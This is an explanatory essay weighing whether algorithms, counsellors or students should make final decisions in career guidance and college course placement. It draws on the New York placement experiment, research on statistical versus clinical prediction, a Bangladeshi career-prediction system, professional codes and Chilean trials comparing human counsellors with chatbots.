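# Whether AI or a person should make the final decision in career guidance based on a student's learning path

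## What is being decided, and how software turns a student's record into a recommendation

Career guidance is the help that schools, colleges and public services give people in choosing a course, qualification or occupation. Counsellors have long used grades and tests to provide it. Software now does part of this work by analysing a student's learning-path data, the record of their courses, grades, test results and study behaviour over time, and producing a score or recommendation. People disagree about whether the software, a counsellor or teacher, or the student should then make the final decision.

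An algorithm, in the broad sense, is any fixed procedure that turns a student's data into a score or recommendation. Some of the algorithms that colleges use are formulas with only a few terms. An AI system is a narrower kind of algorithm, one that a computer has learned from data, as with neural networks and chatbots. Much of the evidence on who decides best concerns tests and formulas, so it matters which kind of algorithm a finding is about.

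### Three decisions under one name

"Career guidance" covers at least three different decisions, and an argument that works for one of them often fails for another.

Guidance in the strict sense is advice that the student is free to reject. Gedrimiene's *Big educational decision coming?* describes a pilot tool of this kind in Finland. Clients of career guidance services, most of them young people from vocational institutions, told the tool about their interests, likes and dislikes. It then listed the ten study programmes that best matched their answers, but did not enrol anyone. Users got most out of the tool late in the process, when they were weighing a few options they already understood, and much less at the start, when they still had to find out what work exists and what they wanted from it. Gedrimiene warns that people intend to turn to such tools when they feel uncertain, and that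 trust at such a moment can become over-reliance.

Placement is an institution's decision to put a student in a particular course, level or school track. The student can complain about the decision but doesn't make it. In the United States, at least 71% of colleges use test scores for placement (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024, *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*). They usually pick a cut score, send students above it to college-level courses and send the rest to remedial ones. Remedial courses cost tuition and earn no credit toward a degree, so a student wrongly placed in one loses money and time. Countries that divide secondary schooling into tracks, such as the Netherlands, face a similar decision about much younger children.

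Institutions also have to decide who gets a counsellor's time. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) describes two American systems that help with this. Purdue University's Course Signals, which began as a pilot in 2007, combined grades, academic history, demographic data and online activity into a red, yellow or green light on the student's course page, and prompted teachers to contact the student. Georgia State University's GPS Advising, launched in 2012, checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when a student goes off course.

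An alert leads to a conversation rather than a placement, but it still matters who gets one, because adviser time is scarce and a student whom the system doesn't flag may never learn that anyone made a choice about them. Dutta also points out that a low prediction can be self-fulfilling if it leads staff to offer less support. It is also hard to tell how much these systems help. Purdue reported better retention with Course Signals, but critics replied that students who took more Course Signals courses had necessarily stayed enrolled longer. Georgia State hired more advisers and gave small completion grants alongside its alerts, and Dutta credits much of the effect to those changes rather than to the model.

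### Who the person is, and what makes a decision final

"A person should decide" doesn't specify who. It could be the student (together with the parents if the student is a minor), the counsellor or teacher who knows the case, or the institution, which acts through its rules as much as through its staff. People tend to forget the institution. When a maths department sets a cut score and testing software later applies it to every new student, people have decided on a policy, but nobody has looked at the individual student.

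The final decision is the choice that takes effect unless someone formally overturns it. A practical way to find it is to ask what would happen to the student if everyone on the staff did nothing from now on. There are four main arrangements:

1. The algorithm decides alone. Its output takes effect and no one reviews individual cases.
2. The algorithm decides unless a person overrides it. Its output takes effect by default, and a counsellor or teacher may depart from it.
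3. A counsellor, teacher or official decides after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. Nothing takes effect until that person acts.
4. The student decides, after advice from the algorithm, from a counsellor, or from both.

A right to override and a duty to decide have different results when the professional does nothing, though they can look similar on paper because both involve a professional and a machine. An overworked counsellor who never opens a student's file lets the algorithm's answer stand if they only have a right to override it. If they have to make the decision themselves, the same neglect leaves the student without a placement, which is at least visible.

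That difference can disappear in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A counsellor who signs every recommendation without reading it makes the final decision in name only. Students are prone to the same bias, as Gedrimiene's warning implies, so leaving the choice to them doesn't remove it.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes three forms of oversight. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while people monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. With a human in the loop, a person validates each output before anyone acts on it. With a human in command, a person holds ultimate authority, including over when and how to use the system. The last two overlap a good deal in the paper's examples. Kandikatla and Radeljić choose between the forms by rating how much the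 output influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

Kandikatla and Radeljić consider a system that predicts student performance and generates study or career recommendations. They rate its influence as high and the consequence of error as medium, and conclude that counsellors or teachers should review each recommendation and discuss it with the student before acting. They rate the consequence of error higher for a bank loan, and so put a human in command. That ranking is open to dispute, since their own list of what can go wrong for students includes lasting damage to employability. None of their three forms of oversight gives the student the final decision, which here stays with the counsellor even after they have talked. Dutta, by contrast, holds that recommendations about what to study should widen the student's options, and that the student should decide. The law also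 has its own distinctions around "automated decisions", which matter mostly for liability.

### How a recommendation is computed

Bergman and colleagues describe the steps in unusual detail because they built placement formulas for seven community colleges in New York State before testing them in an experiment. The formulas are simple statistical ones, but an AI system that predicts student outcomes goes through much the same stages.

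The process starts with the records of past students. For each college, the team gathered placement-test scores, high-school grade averages and, where available, class rank, type of diploma and years since leaving school. Some colleges had kept transcripts only as images, so people had to type them in.

The next step is to choose what to predict. Student records have no column for "readiness", so someone has to pick a recorded event to stand in for it. College staff agreed to count a student as successful if he or she earned a C or better in the first college-level course. If they had chosen a B or a completed degree instead, the formula would have ranked students differently.

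The third step is to fit a model, which means finding the weights that best link the past students' data to their results. In simplified form:

predicted chance of a C or better = α₀ + α₁ × (high-school grade average) + α₂ × (placement-test score) + further terms

Bergman and colleagues estimated the weights (the α's) on older cohorts and checked the fit on the most recent one. They kept the model linear partly because the colleges' placement software couldn't run a more complex one. Researchers on career recommendation usually use more complex models. *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024), a review of 38 studies of machine learning for career recommendation in higher education, found that the most common were random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), support vector machines (which draw boundaries between groups) and neural networks.

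Such records leave most of the difference between students who pass and those who fail unexplained. Placement-test scores typically accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and roughly 10% in maths. High-school grades typically added another 10% in each subject.

The model then turns a new applicant's data into a predicted probability, say 0.52. To use it for placement, the college needs a cut point, the probability at or above which a student gets the higher placement. Bergman and colleagues gave each department a spreadsheet showing the share of students who would enter the college-level course at various cut points, and the share of those who would pass. In their hypothetical English example, 40% of students enter the course under the old test rule, and 60% of them pass. With a cut point of 0.45 on the new formula, 75% would enter, and 60% of them would still pass.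 Faculty at the real colleges chose cut points that kept pass rates where they had been, which generally meant admitting more students.

The team could fit the model only to students who had gone straight into the college-level course, because only they had a grade in it. This is known as the problem of selective labels. Outcomes are known only for the students whom an earlier rule let in, so the model has to guess about the rest. For example, the old rule sent applicants with strong school grades and a poor test score to remedial classes, so the records don't show how they would have done in the college-level course. More careful fitting doesn't solve this, and neither does adding more years of data from the same rule. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists student placement alongside medical testing, hiring and credit among the fields where researchers have run into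 the problem.

In the seven colleges, this problem nearly doubled the prediction error for English but made almost no difference in maths. Bergman and colleagues could measure this only because their experiment put students into college-level courses that the old rule would have kept them out of. A college that has never varied its rule has no such comparison, so it can't easily tell how much the problem affects its own model.

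### A neural network for computing students

*An Integrated System for Real-Time Student Assessment and Career Guidance* (Faruque, Hossain and Khushbu, 2026) describes a more recent system from Bangladesh, a web platform for undergraduates in computer science and software engineering. Students build a profile of their skills, interests and related activities, and the platform matches them with teachers who set tasks, mark the work and chat with them. A separate component, a multilayer perceptron (a basic kind of neural network), predicts careers by dividing 100 percentage points among six fields: artificial intelligence, data science, development, security, software engineering and interface design. The platform labels the top field the student's "primary goal" and the runner-up the "secondary goal", but the student is free to ignore this guidance.

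The paper reports a validation accuracy of 94.71% for the network and describes the network's percentages as the likelihood of success in each field. That accuracy almost certainly doesn't mean the network can predict where a student will do well about 95% of the time.

The 2026 paper does not spell out what its accuracy figure measures agreement with. The figure comes from the group's previous article, *Decision support system to reveal future career over students' survey* (Faruque, Akter and Khushbu, 2025). An earlier preprint on the same project, *Unlocking Futures* (Faruque, Khushbu and Akter, 2024), shows how the team made its labels. Students filled in an online form that asked, "In the future, which field are you most interested in pursuing?" The team sorted each answer into one of the six fields and treated it as the student's "career". The model then predicted that answer from what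 the same student had written about skills and activities. A correct prediction in the preprint therefore matched the student's own stated preference, and nobody had observed which careers the students went on to have or whether they succeeded in them.

The 2025 data may differ. The share of students aiming for software development is 16.4% in the 2026 paper and about 19% in the preprint, so the team probably enlarged or revised its survey. But the 2026 paper describes the same recruitment method, kind of online form and six labels, and its chart of the survey data shows students' preferred fields. Students' stated preference is therefore by far the most likely standard behind the 94.71% figure too.

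The preprint's test covered only 44 students, which is one reason to be cautious about such a figure. The best model, a support vector machine, got 39 of them right, or 88.63%. With so few students, one more or one fewer correct result moves the accuracy by over two percentage points, and a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 95%.

The second is the cleaning of the data. Many respondents had listed skills that did not fit the career they named, which Faruque and colleagues attributed to students not reading the form properly. They deleted the worst mismatches and adjusted some of the others to make the skills and careers match. Some of those students may well have been careless, but others may have been undecided, or drawn to a field they hadn't yet trained for. The 2026 paper presents the system as a help to such students, whose abilities and interests do not fully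 align. Removing them makes the remaining answers easier to predict but leaves the model with less data on the people who need advice most.

The sample outputs also indicate that the model is largely sorting the student's own words into a category. A student who enters machine learning, data science, cybersecurity and information security analysis gets "security" as the top field, at 52.13%. One who includes software engineering in a longer list gets software engineering, at 56.94%. The 2026 paper credits these outputs to the neural network, but the preprint credited the same leading percentages to its support vector machine, so it isn't clear which model produced them. In the preprint, the researchers also dropped the column on courses before fitting any model because they judged it irrelevant to career choice. Very little of a learning path, in the usual sense of courses taken and grades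 earned, went into the model.

A student who has trouble naming a direction may still find the tool useful, because it groups scattered interests under one heading and lists matching jobs and master's programmes. Most of those who tried the platform liked it. But "software engineering, 57%" does not measure a student's chance of success, and a college that used it that way to decide who gets a place on a course would be misreading it.

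### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a model does predict the right thing, and it gives a student who wants to take advanced mathematics a 0.58 chance of passing. Should she enrol?

The standard answer comes from decision theory. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule for classification in general: choose the option with the lowest expected cost, using the predicted probabilities as weights. For the student, let passing be worth b and let failing cost c, both measured against not taking the course, which counts as zero. If p is the chance of passing, the expected value of enrolling is

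p × b − (1 − p) × c

and this is above zero exactly when

p > c / (b + c).

If passing is worth 4 and failing is worth −4, the threshold for enrolling is 4/8, or 0.50. Her probability of passing, 0.58, is above it, and enrolling has an expected value of 2.32 − 1.68 = 0.64. If failing is instead worth −8, perhaps because a failed course would end her scholarship, the threshold rises to 8/12, or 0.67. The expected value drops to 2.32 − 3.36 = −1.04, and she should not enroll, even though the prediction is the same. With p at 0.58, the recommendation changes once failing is about 1.4 times as bad as passing is good, and her grades and test scores can't be used to determine whether failing would be that bad for her.

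The calculation assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 58% of students with a prediction of 0.58 do pass. Dutta notes that calibration differs from accuracy and that developers frequently neglect it. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, setting a threshold directly from the costs requires a calibrated model and plentiful, representative data. Selective labels can make the data unrepresentative, because the students whom an earlier rule let in are not typical of everyone who now applies.

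Valuing staying out at zero is also a simplification. If she would otherwise take a statistics course that is worth 1 to her, the expected value of advanced mathematics has to exceed 1. With b and c both at 4, the threshold becomes 5/8, or 0.625, and the answer changes to no. A model that predicts only whether she will pass mathematics does not estimate how good her alternative is.

So a cut point is a value judgement, whether or not anyone has discussed it as one. Every cut point implies a ratio of c to b. A college that admits students at 0.60 is treating a failure as 1.5 times as bad as a pass is good, and one that admits them at 0.45 is treating it as about 0.8 times as bad. The faculty in New York wanted to keep pass rates where they were, not to weigh failure against success. But that aim fixed a ratio for every student who sat the test, including those for whom failing the course would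 have been far more or far less harmful than the ratio assumed.

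## The case for letting the algorithm decide

A college can accept that every cut point is a value judgement and still want the algorithm to have the last word. Faculty would settle the cut point once, in the open, and the formula would apply it to everyone. The argument for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. Statistical rules predict measurable outcomes, such as whether a student will pass a course, at least as well as experts do.
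2. A rule treats like cases alike, and outsiders can audit it.
3. The outcome that the rule predicts is the one that matters to the student.
4. So the rule's answer should take effect, and staff should not depart from it case by case.

Many people who would gladly show a counsellor an algorithm's prediction would object to forbidding her to ignore it. Defenders of the ban expect that a counsellor who can override the algorithm whenever she feels sure will reintroduce her own errors, though whether overrides do harm should be tested by experiment. The argument also applies much better to placement than to guidance, since a student is free to reject advice.

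### Formulas against experts

The claim about accuracy goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of using information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert reviews the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines it in a fixed way. Meehl gathered about twenty studies that compared the two methods, on outcomes such as success in training and relapse into crime, and found almost none in which the experts predicted more accurately.

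In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared how well a formula and counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted students' first-year grades. The formula used only school rank and an aptitude test. The counsellors also had further test results and an interview with each student, but their predictions were no more accurate.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that formulas also predicted job performance and academic grades better than people's overall judgements did, though their advantage was smaller for grades.

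The usual explanation for why formulas predict better is that they give school grades the same weight for every student, while a person's weighting changes from day to day. People also give too much weight to a vivid interview and seldom find out how their past predictions turned out. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg, the doctor should ignore the formula. Defenders of formulas reply that experts see such exceptions far more often than they occur.

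Most of this research is about simple formulas, not modern AI systems, and many of the studies found that the formulas and people performed about equally well. That may still be enough to justify letting the algorithm decide, because a formula costs much less than an hour of a counsellor's time.

### Treating like cases alike

Bergman and colleagues published a typical example of their maths formulas, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Ten more points of school average, on a 100-point scale, raise the predicted chance of a C or better by about 30 percentage points, while ten more points on the algebra test raise it by about 4. A GED, the American certificate of high-school equivalency, lowers it by about 19. A student straight out of school with an average of 80 and an algebra score of 50 has a predicted chance of roughly 0.30, and with an average of 85 it would be roughly 0.45. If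 the college sends her to a remedial course, she can find out exactly why and what would have changed the answer, which few counsellors could tell her about their own decisions.

Faculty can also spot oddities by reading a formula this simple. About 37% of the students in the experiment had no school average on file, and the example formula gives such students a flat credit instead. If the team entered the missing averages as zeros, which would explain why the credit is so large, the credit is worth as much as a school average of about 86, compared with a mean of 78 among students who had an average on file. The credit may be fair, since it reflects how such students did in the past, but faculty would want to know about it.

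However, the algorithm's decisions are consistent only within each college. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023), a follow-up of the same seven colleges, reports cut points ranging from 26% to 73% for maths and from 45% to 67% for English. A student with an even chance of passing maths would have entered the college-level course at three of the five colleges that used a maths formula, and a remedial course at the other two. In effect, the college with the 26% cut point was treating a failure as about a third as bad as a pass is good, and the one with the 73% cut point was treating it as 2.7 times as bad.

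A defender of the algorithm can answer that these differences are at least visible, whereas two counsellors who disagreed just as much might never find out. The differences are numbers in a table, so a state university system that disliked them could change them at one meeting.

How far this applies to AI depends on the system. A neural network normally returns the same output for the same record, but auditors can't read its reasons from a short list of weights, so they have to feed it test cases and compare the results. A chatbot may give different answers when asked twice about the same student, so consistency is an argument against a college letting one decide placement.

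### The seven-college experiment

Bergman and colleagues came close to directly testing what happens when an algorithm makes the final decision. Their trial covered 12,526 students who entered the seven New York colleges between 2016 and 2018 and had to take a placement test. After the test, software randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. In the first, the college's existing cut scores determined the placement, nearly always on ACCUPLACER, the most widely used placement test in the United States. In the second, the college's own formula determined it. The formula's inputs differed slightly between colleges. One college added state maths exam results, for example, and another used no placement-test scores. Neither students nor teachers knew who was in which group.

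*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) explains that a student placed in a remedial course had to complete it before registering for the college-level one, unless she won a special appeal. A student placed in the college-level course did not have to take it. According to Bergman and colleagues, about 81% of the students whom the algorithm placed enrolled in the course it recommended.

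The main results were as follows. The pass rates in the last two rows cover the students' whole time in the study.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placements that differed from the test's | 23% | 55% |
| of which higher | 15% | 49% |
| of which lower | 8% | 6% |
| Rise in placement in the college-level course | 6.6 points | 32.2 points |
| Rise in first-term enrolment in a college-level course | 2.6 points | 13.6 points |
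| Rise in share of all students passing one in the first term | 1.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Pass rate, students whom only the algorithm would place higher | 50% | 53% |
| Pass rate, students whom only the test would place higher | 40% | 41% |

The 23% for maths is a share of everyone in the algorithm group, including students who took no maths test. Among the 5,224 who took one, the share is 28%.

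Most changes were upward because faculty had set the cut points to keep pass rates steady, not to limit numbers. Pass rates did hold steady, with students in the algorithm group passing 63% of the college-level credits they attempted, compared with 64% in the test group.

The last two rows of the table, which cover only the students on whom the two methods disagreed, are the best evidence that the algorithm sorted students better than the test did. Students whom only the algorithm would have let into the college-level course passed more often than those whom only the test would have let in, by 10 points in maths and 12 in English. The gaps were wider in the first term alone, at about 16 and 13 points. Even so, roughly half of the students chosen only by the algorithm did not pass.

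Students in the algorithm group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than students in the test group, who typically attempted 3.5. They also earned 0.56 more college credits, on a base of 16.8. That gain is statistically borderline and equals about one extra three-credit course for every five students. Among students placed in both subjects, the gain was 1.3 credits, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

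The average student saved about $150, mainly by taking fewer remedial courses. Colleges paid about $140 more per student than for testing alone, largely because staff had to type in school transcripts. Bergman and colleagues estimate that this extra cost would fall to $40 once the system was running. For students, colleges and government combined, the algorithm cost $240 less per student. Litschwartz and colleagues point out that colleges don't save money by teaching fewer remedial courses, because they also lose the tuition. Colleges, which have to adopt the algorithm, therefore have the weakest financial reason to do so.

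The US Department of Education reviewed an earlier report on the trial, *Who Should Take College-Level Courses* (Barnett, Kopko and colleagues, 2020), and found that it met the department's standards without reservations, because the assignment was random and few students dropped out of the data. However, Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (*Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students*, 2021) registered the trial only in June 2021, two and a half years after the last placements, so readers can't use the registration to check which outcomes the team had planned to examine. This matters little for the large shifts in placement but more for the findings on particular groups of students.

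#### Who gained

The maths formula raised women's rate of college-level placement by 14 points, while men's rate barely changed. In English, the rate rose by 38.5 points for Black students and 29.7 points for white students. In maths, it rose less for Hispanic students (3.6 points) than for white students (10.7 points).

Bergman and colleagues also tested whether students who were equally likely to pass had the same chance of a college-level placement. Selective labels usually make this impossible to measure, but at one of the seven colleges nearly every student would have qualified for the college-level course under at least one of the two methods, and random assignment gave the team a fair sample of their results. Under the maths test, Black students there were about 15 points less likely to get a college-level placement than white students who were equally likely to pass. Under the algorithm,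 the gap was about 6 points. The gap for Hispanic students fell from 14 points to between 1 and 2, and the gap between women and men fell from 13 points to 2. Under the algorithm, neither the Hispanic gap nor the gender gap was statistically different from zero.

In English, the algorithm's gaps at this college were almost zero, compared with 21 points for Black students and 13 for Hispanic students under the test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the estimated gap between white and Hispanic students is exactly zero, with a margin of error of zero. That almost certainly means the formula put all of these students in the college-level course, so it could not have favoured either group. Equal treatment of equally able students is also only one of several definitions of fairness, and they can conflict.

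#### How good the predictions were

At the same college, the team could also measure how much selective labels harm a model's predictions. They compared the usual kind of model, fitted only to students whom the old test would have let into the college-level course, with one fitted without that restriction. The two models made nearly the same predictions in maths, with a correlation of 0.94, but in English the correlation was only 0.22. The restricted English model had a mean squared error (the average squared gap between the prediction and the result) of 0.39, against 0.23 for the unrestricted one.

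Giving every student a 50% chance, without looking at their records, would produce an error of 0.25. At this college, a model fitted in the ordinary way predicted English results less accurately than that guess, and the better model was only slightly more accurate than it. The other six colleges may not have done as badly, since the algorithm's picks passed more often across the trial as a whole. But even if formulas generally match experts, a particular college's formula may still predict poorly.

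### A test is not a counsellor

The trial compared one rule with another, and its obvious gap is that it had no group in which a counsellor read the student's file and decided. ACCUPLACER was also a weak comparison, particularly in English, where its scores explained almost none of the variation in who passed.

Defenders can reply that the realistic alternative to the algorithm was the test, because most American colleges place students by test score and few could find enough counsellors to study thousands of files in the weeks before term. For evidence of how a counsellor would have done, they can cite Sarbin and the decades of comparisons since.

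This is a good reply for the colleges in the trial, because they already let a rule decide and the new rule was better. It is less helpful to a school where a teacher who has known the student for years now makes the decision. The studies in Meehl's tradition make it doubtful that the teacher would predict grades better than a formula, but most of them compare the expert's predictions with the formula's. They provide less evidence about a teacher who sees the formula's answer and only occasionally departs from it, which a binding rule would forbid.

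### More places or better sorting

The algorithm ranked students differently and also let more of them into college-level courses. If most of the benefit came from the extra places, colleges could have achieved it by lowering their old cut scores, without a predictive algorithm.

Kopko and colleagues followed students for nine terms, or four and a half years, comparing those placed in courses by an algorithm with those placed by a test. By the end, 53% of the algorithm group had completed college-level English with a C or better, against 51% of the test group. In maths, where the algorithm had moved up far fewer students, there was no reliable difference after the first term. About 21% of each group had earned a credential. The changes in placement had not narrowed the gaps in course completion between men and women, between racial groups, or between richer and poorer students.

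These averages include many students whose placement the algorithm did not change, which dilutes any effect. Litschwartz and colleagues therefore looked separately at students whom the two methods placed differently. They combined the New York data with a similar trial at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, covering 29,999 students in total. Students whom the algorithm moved up were about 8 percentage points more likely to complete the college-level course within nine terms than similar students whom the test had sent to remedial classes, and they earned about two more credits. Those with weak school averages gained at least as much as the rest.

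In English, students whom the algorithm moved down were 7 percentage points less likely to complete the college-level course than similar students whom the test had let in, and 5 points less likely to earn a credential or transfer to a four-year college. The estimates for maths were also negative, but too imprecise to rule out chance. The groups were small (740 students in English and 944 in maths), but if better prediction was what helped, it is hard to explain why only the students sent to the higher course benefited, since the algorithm had assessed both groups by the same formula.

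Instead of using a weighted formula, faculty at the colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin set a threshold on each of several measures, such as a school average somewhere between 2.3 and 3.0 on the American four-point scale. A student who met any one of them got into the college-level course, and nobody could move down. Among students moved up in English, completion rose by 15 percentage points there, against 5 in New York. The two groups of students differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but the results don't suggest that the statistical modelling was worth the extra effort.

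The New York faculty agreed to admit more students because the formula showed them that pass rates would hold. If they had instead lowered the test's cut scores until the same number got in, they would have admitted a different set of students, and pass rates might well have dropped, though the trial had no group that tested this. Defenders can therefore reasonably argue that the formula deserves credit for making the expansion acceptable to the people who had to approve it, even if most of the benefit came from admitting more students.

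That answer supports using the formula to raise students' placements, but not to lower them. CAPR, the research centre behind both trials, draws much the same conclusion in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*. It advises colleges to give students the highest placement possible and to choose a method that limits the risk of lowering anyone's.

### Passing a course, gaining from it, and choosing a career

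The students whom the algorithm moved down also show a flaw in the claim that the predicted outcome is what matters. The algorithm correctly predicted that they were less likely to pass. When the test let such students into college-level English, only 41% passed, well below the rate for the students the algorithm chose. But they would still have been better off in that course than in the remedial one. The decision depended on whether remedial work would help, but the algorithm estimated only how likely a student was to pass.

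Bergman and colleagues also estimated which students would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies from person to person, and put the share at 10% of students in maths and 6% in English. An algorithm that placed students by expected benefit would change 63% of maths placements compared with one that placed them by their chance of passing. Replacing the test with the algorithm had changed far fewer, so maths placements depended more on what was predicted than on whether a test or an algorithm was used.

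The few students who seemed to gain from remedial maths had higher school averages and algebra scores than everyone else, so a rule based on the chance of passing would tend to put them in the college-level course. A college shouldn't base a policy on that profile, because the team could estimate benefits only from students on whom the two methods disagreed, and the results for everyone else are extrapolations.

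A defender can fairly argue that this is a reason to give the algorithm a better target, not to take the decision away from it, since a counsellor can't see how a student would have done in the other course either. But a better target is harder to build. The team could estimate benefits only because chance had decided which course many students took. A college that wanted its own estimates would need to place some students by lot for a while, or find an equally good substitute.

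Suitable careers are even harder to predict, because passing first-year English is a step towards many occupations but reveals little about which would suit a particular student. Outcomes that might reveal this, such as whether someone is still glad of the choice at forty, take decades to observe, and by then the occupation may have changed greatly. Selective labels are also a worse problem here, because the records show how nurses fared in nursing but not how they would have fared as accountants. People also disagree about what counts as success. One student will accept lower pay to stay near her family, while another would move across the country for a better job.

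Defenders can reply that counsellors lack the same knowledge, and that a prediction of earnings or completion is better than a counsellor's hunch. That is a persuasive reason to show students the prediction, but it doesn't justify binding them to it, because even an accurate forecast of earnings can't settle how much a student should care about earnings. Defenders can still make the narrower claim that when a college must quickly decide whether thousands of new students may start college-level maths or English, a tested formula should be able to admit a student to the course without anyone's approval.

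## The case for giving a counsellor or teacher the final decision

Suppose a student applies to a community college with a school average of 76. It was 84 until her mother fell ill and she began spending her evenings looking after two younger brothers. In Bergman and colleagues' example maths formula, those eight points lower her predicted chance of passing by about 24 percentage points, which could easily put her in a remedial course. The formula can't distinguish her from a student who found the work too hard, because both have a 76 on file. A counsellor who knows about her mother's illness, and that an aunt has since moved in to help, has a good reason to put her in the college-level course.

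People who would give a counsellor or teacher the final decision believe that enough students are like her to justify having a person decide every case. They add that a professional can question the student, give reasons she can dispute, and must answer for the decision under a professional code. The argument suits placement best, because the institution will decide anyway, either through a rule or a member of staff. In guidance, its defenders would also have to show that a counsellor is entitled to make a choice that otherwise belongs to the student.

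### Facts that are missing from the file

A student's record leaves out most of the circumstances behind the grades. An illness, a night job or a move between schools shows up only as lower grades, if at all. Such facts can justify ignoring a formula, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. But the Minnesota counsellors in Sarbin's study presumably heard some of these facts in interviews and still did no better than the formula.

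Defenders can reply that an average over all students hides the cases where a counsellor's judgement helps. She may be right about the sick mother but cancel out that gain by wrongly trusting a hunch that another student lacks drive. This is plausible, but it supports the counsellor only when she relies on specific facts that somebody could check.

Chatbots also weaken the argument, because a student can tell one about her sick mother, which a placement formula has no field for. But a chatbot depends on what the student thinks to mention, whereas a teacher who sees her every day may notice that something is wrong before she brings it up, and can ring the family to check. This is a real advantage, though a much smaller one for a college adviser who first meets the student in the week before term.

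Counsellors also value being able to question what a student asks for. *AI Gives Clients What They Want but Not Always What They Need*, an article from Euroguidance, a European network of guidance centres, argues that counselling looks for the concern behind the client's question. Counselling challenges assumptions and may leave the client uncertain and uncomfortable for a while. A tool built to answer questions is less likely to do this.

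The education news site EdSurge describes a student in North Carolina to whom a classroom quiz had recommended dermatology. When she asked a general-purpose chatbot which colleges would suit her, it discussed climate and suggested a university near a beach. A good counsellor would probably have asked what she thought of dermatology before naming any colleges, although the human counsellor she had already spoken to gave her a couple of suggestions and said she could also try a chatbot.

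A counsellor's reasons are less exact than a simple formula's but easier for a student to challenge. If a counsellor says a student will struggle because she works thirty hours a week, she can tell him she has just left the job, and he can change his mind on the spot. If the result came from a formula, she would need someone with the authority to override it.

### What careers bodies and advisers claim

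A careers adviser can be held to account under a professional code. The *Code of Ethics* of the Career Development Institute, the professional body for careers advisers in the UK, makes members accountable for their work and subjects them to a complaints and discipline procedure. A student who thinks a member has treated her badly can therefore make a formal complaint, although legal liability for a wrong decision is a separate matter. The institute's *Code of Ethics 2024* adds a recommendation that members keep up with AI and understand it critically.

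Career Professionals of Canada's *Supporting Ethical, Responsible, and Human-Centred AI Use in Career Development* sets out ten principles for using AI. It says that technology can support career professionals but does not replace their expertise, ethical judgement or accountability.

These are reasons to involve a professional, but they don't show that the professional should decide. Under the UK code's principle of autonomy, members should encourage clients' independence and enable them to make decisions in their own best interests, so overruling a client's choice of career would be hard to reconcile with the code. CICA's *Changes to the Code of Ethics* (2026), from the Australian careers industry council, also assumes that the client decides when it describes practitioners as working with people who are making significant decisions.

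For *Integrating AI and Human Careers Guidance in Higher Education*, Robertson (2026) interviewed eleven careers professionals at UK universities, whose use of AI ranged from never to every session. As a group they thought AI worked well for drafting CVs, preparing interview questions and analysing the labour market if someone checked the output. They did not think it could replace a person's empathy or understanding of a student's circumstances.

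They also worried about its effects on students. One complained that "everybody's CV ends up reading the same", and another that students who use AI for everything lose the ability to analyse their own skills. The second worry is especially relevant to career choice, because a student who can't describe her own strengths will struggle to judge any recommendation, whether it comes from AI or a person.

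The interviews are good evidence of how advisers see their work but much weaker evidence that they are right, because the eleven advisers were judging whether software could do their own jobs and Robertson did not measure what happened to students. These advisers want a "human in the loop", but Robertson's blended model does not take the choice of career away from the student.

### Two Chilean trials of people against chatbots

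Two large experiments in Chile compared people with chatbots directly. Both involved Elige Educar, a charity that tries to attract able students into teaching. Its programme *Quiero Ser Profe* ("I want to be a teacher") contacts school leavers before they apply to university. Chilean applicants rank up to ten combinations of university and degree, and a central system assigns places based on these rankings, their grades and their exam scores.

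*Humans versus Chatbots* (Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier trial, which involved 40,813 students who had all said they might be interested in education or the social sciences. Forty-three tutors recruited from teacher-training courses messaged one group on WhatsApp, following a script about teaching's rewards, pay, holidays and standing in society. A second group received nearly the same content from a rule-based chatbot, which followed a decision tree and could not compose its own replies. A control group received nothing.

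The tutors raised the share of students who put a teaching degree first by about 1.25 percentage points, and enrolment in teaching degrees rose by 0.9 points. The scripted chatbot's effects were a third to a half as large, and generally too small to distinguish from chance.

Ajzenman and colleagues advise caution about the enrolment figure because students in the different groups competed for places. If a student encouraged by a tutor took a place that would otherwise have gone to a student in the control group, the gap between the groups would grow without Chile gaining a teacher.

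For the 2024–25 admissions cycle, the researchers replaced the scripted chatbot with Kai, which writes each reply with generative AI. The trial's registration, *Humans versus Smartbots* (Ajzenman, 2024), lists the model as "ChatGPT-4mini", which was small even for that year. In *Can AI Replace Human Counselors at Scale?*, Ajzenman, Del Toro Mijares and colleagues (2026) found that this time the chatbot had the clearer effect. Kai made students who were already interested in teaching more likely to rank a teaching degree first, and it increased the share of teaching degrees among their choices. The estimates for the human counsellors were smaller and not statistically significant.

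| | 2021–22 trial | 2024–25 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 40,813 | About 41,000 |
| People | Trainee teachers with a script | Trained counsellors, typically education students |
| Chatbot | Scripted, rule-based | Kai, generative AI |
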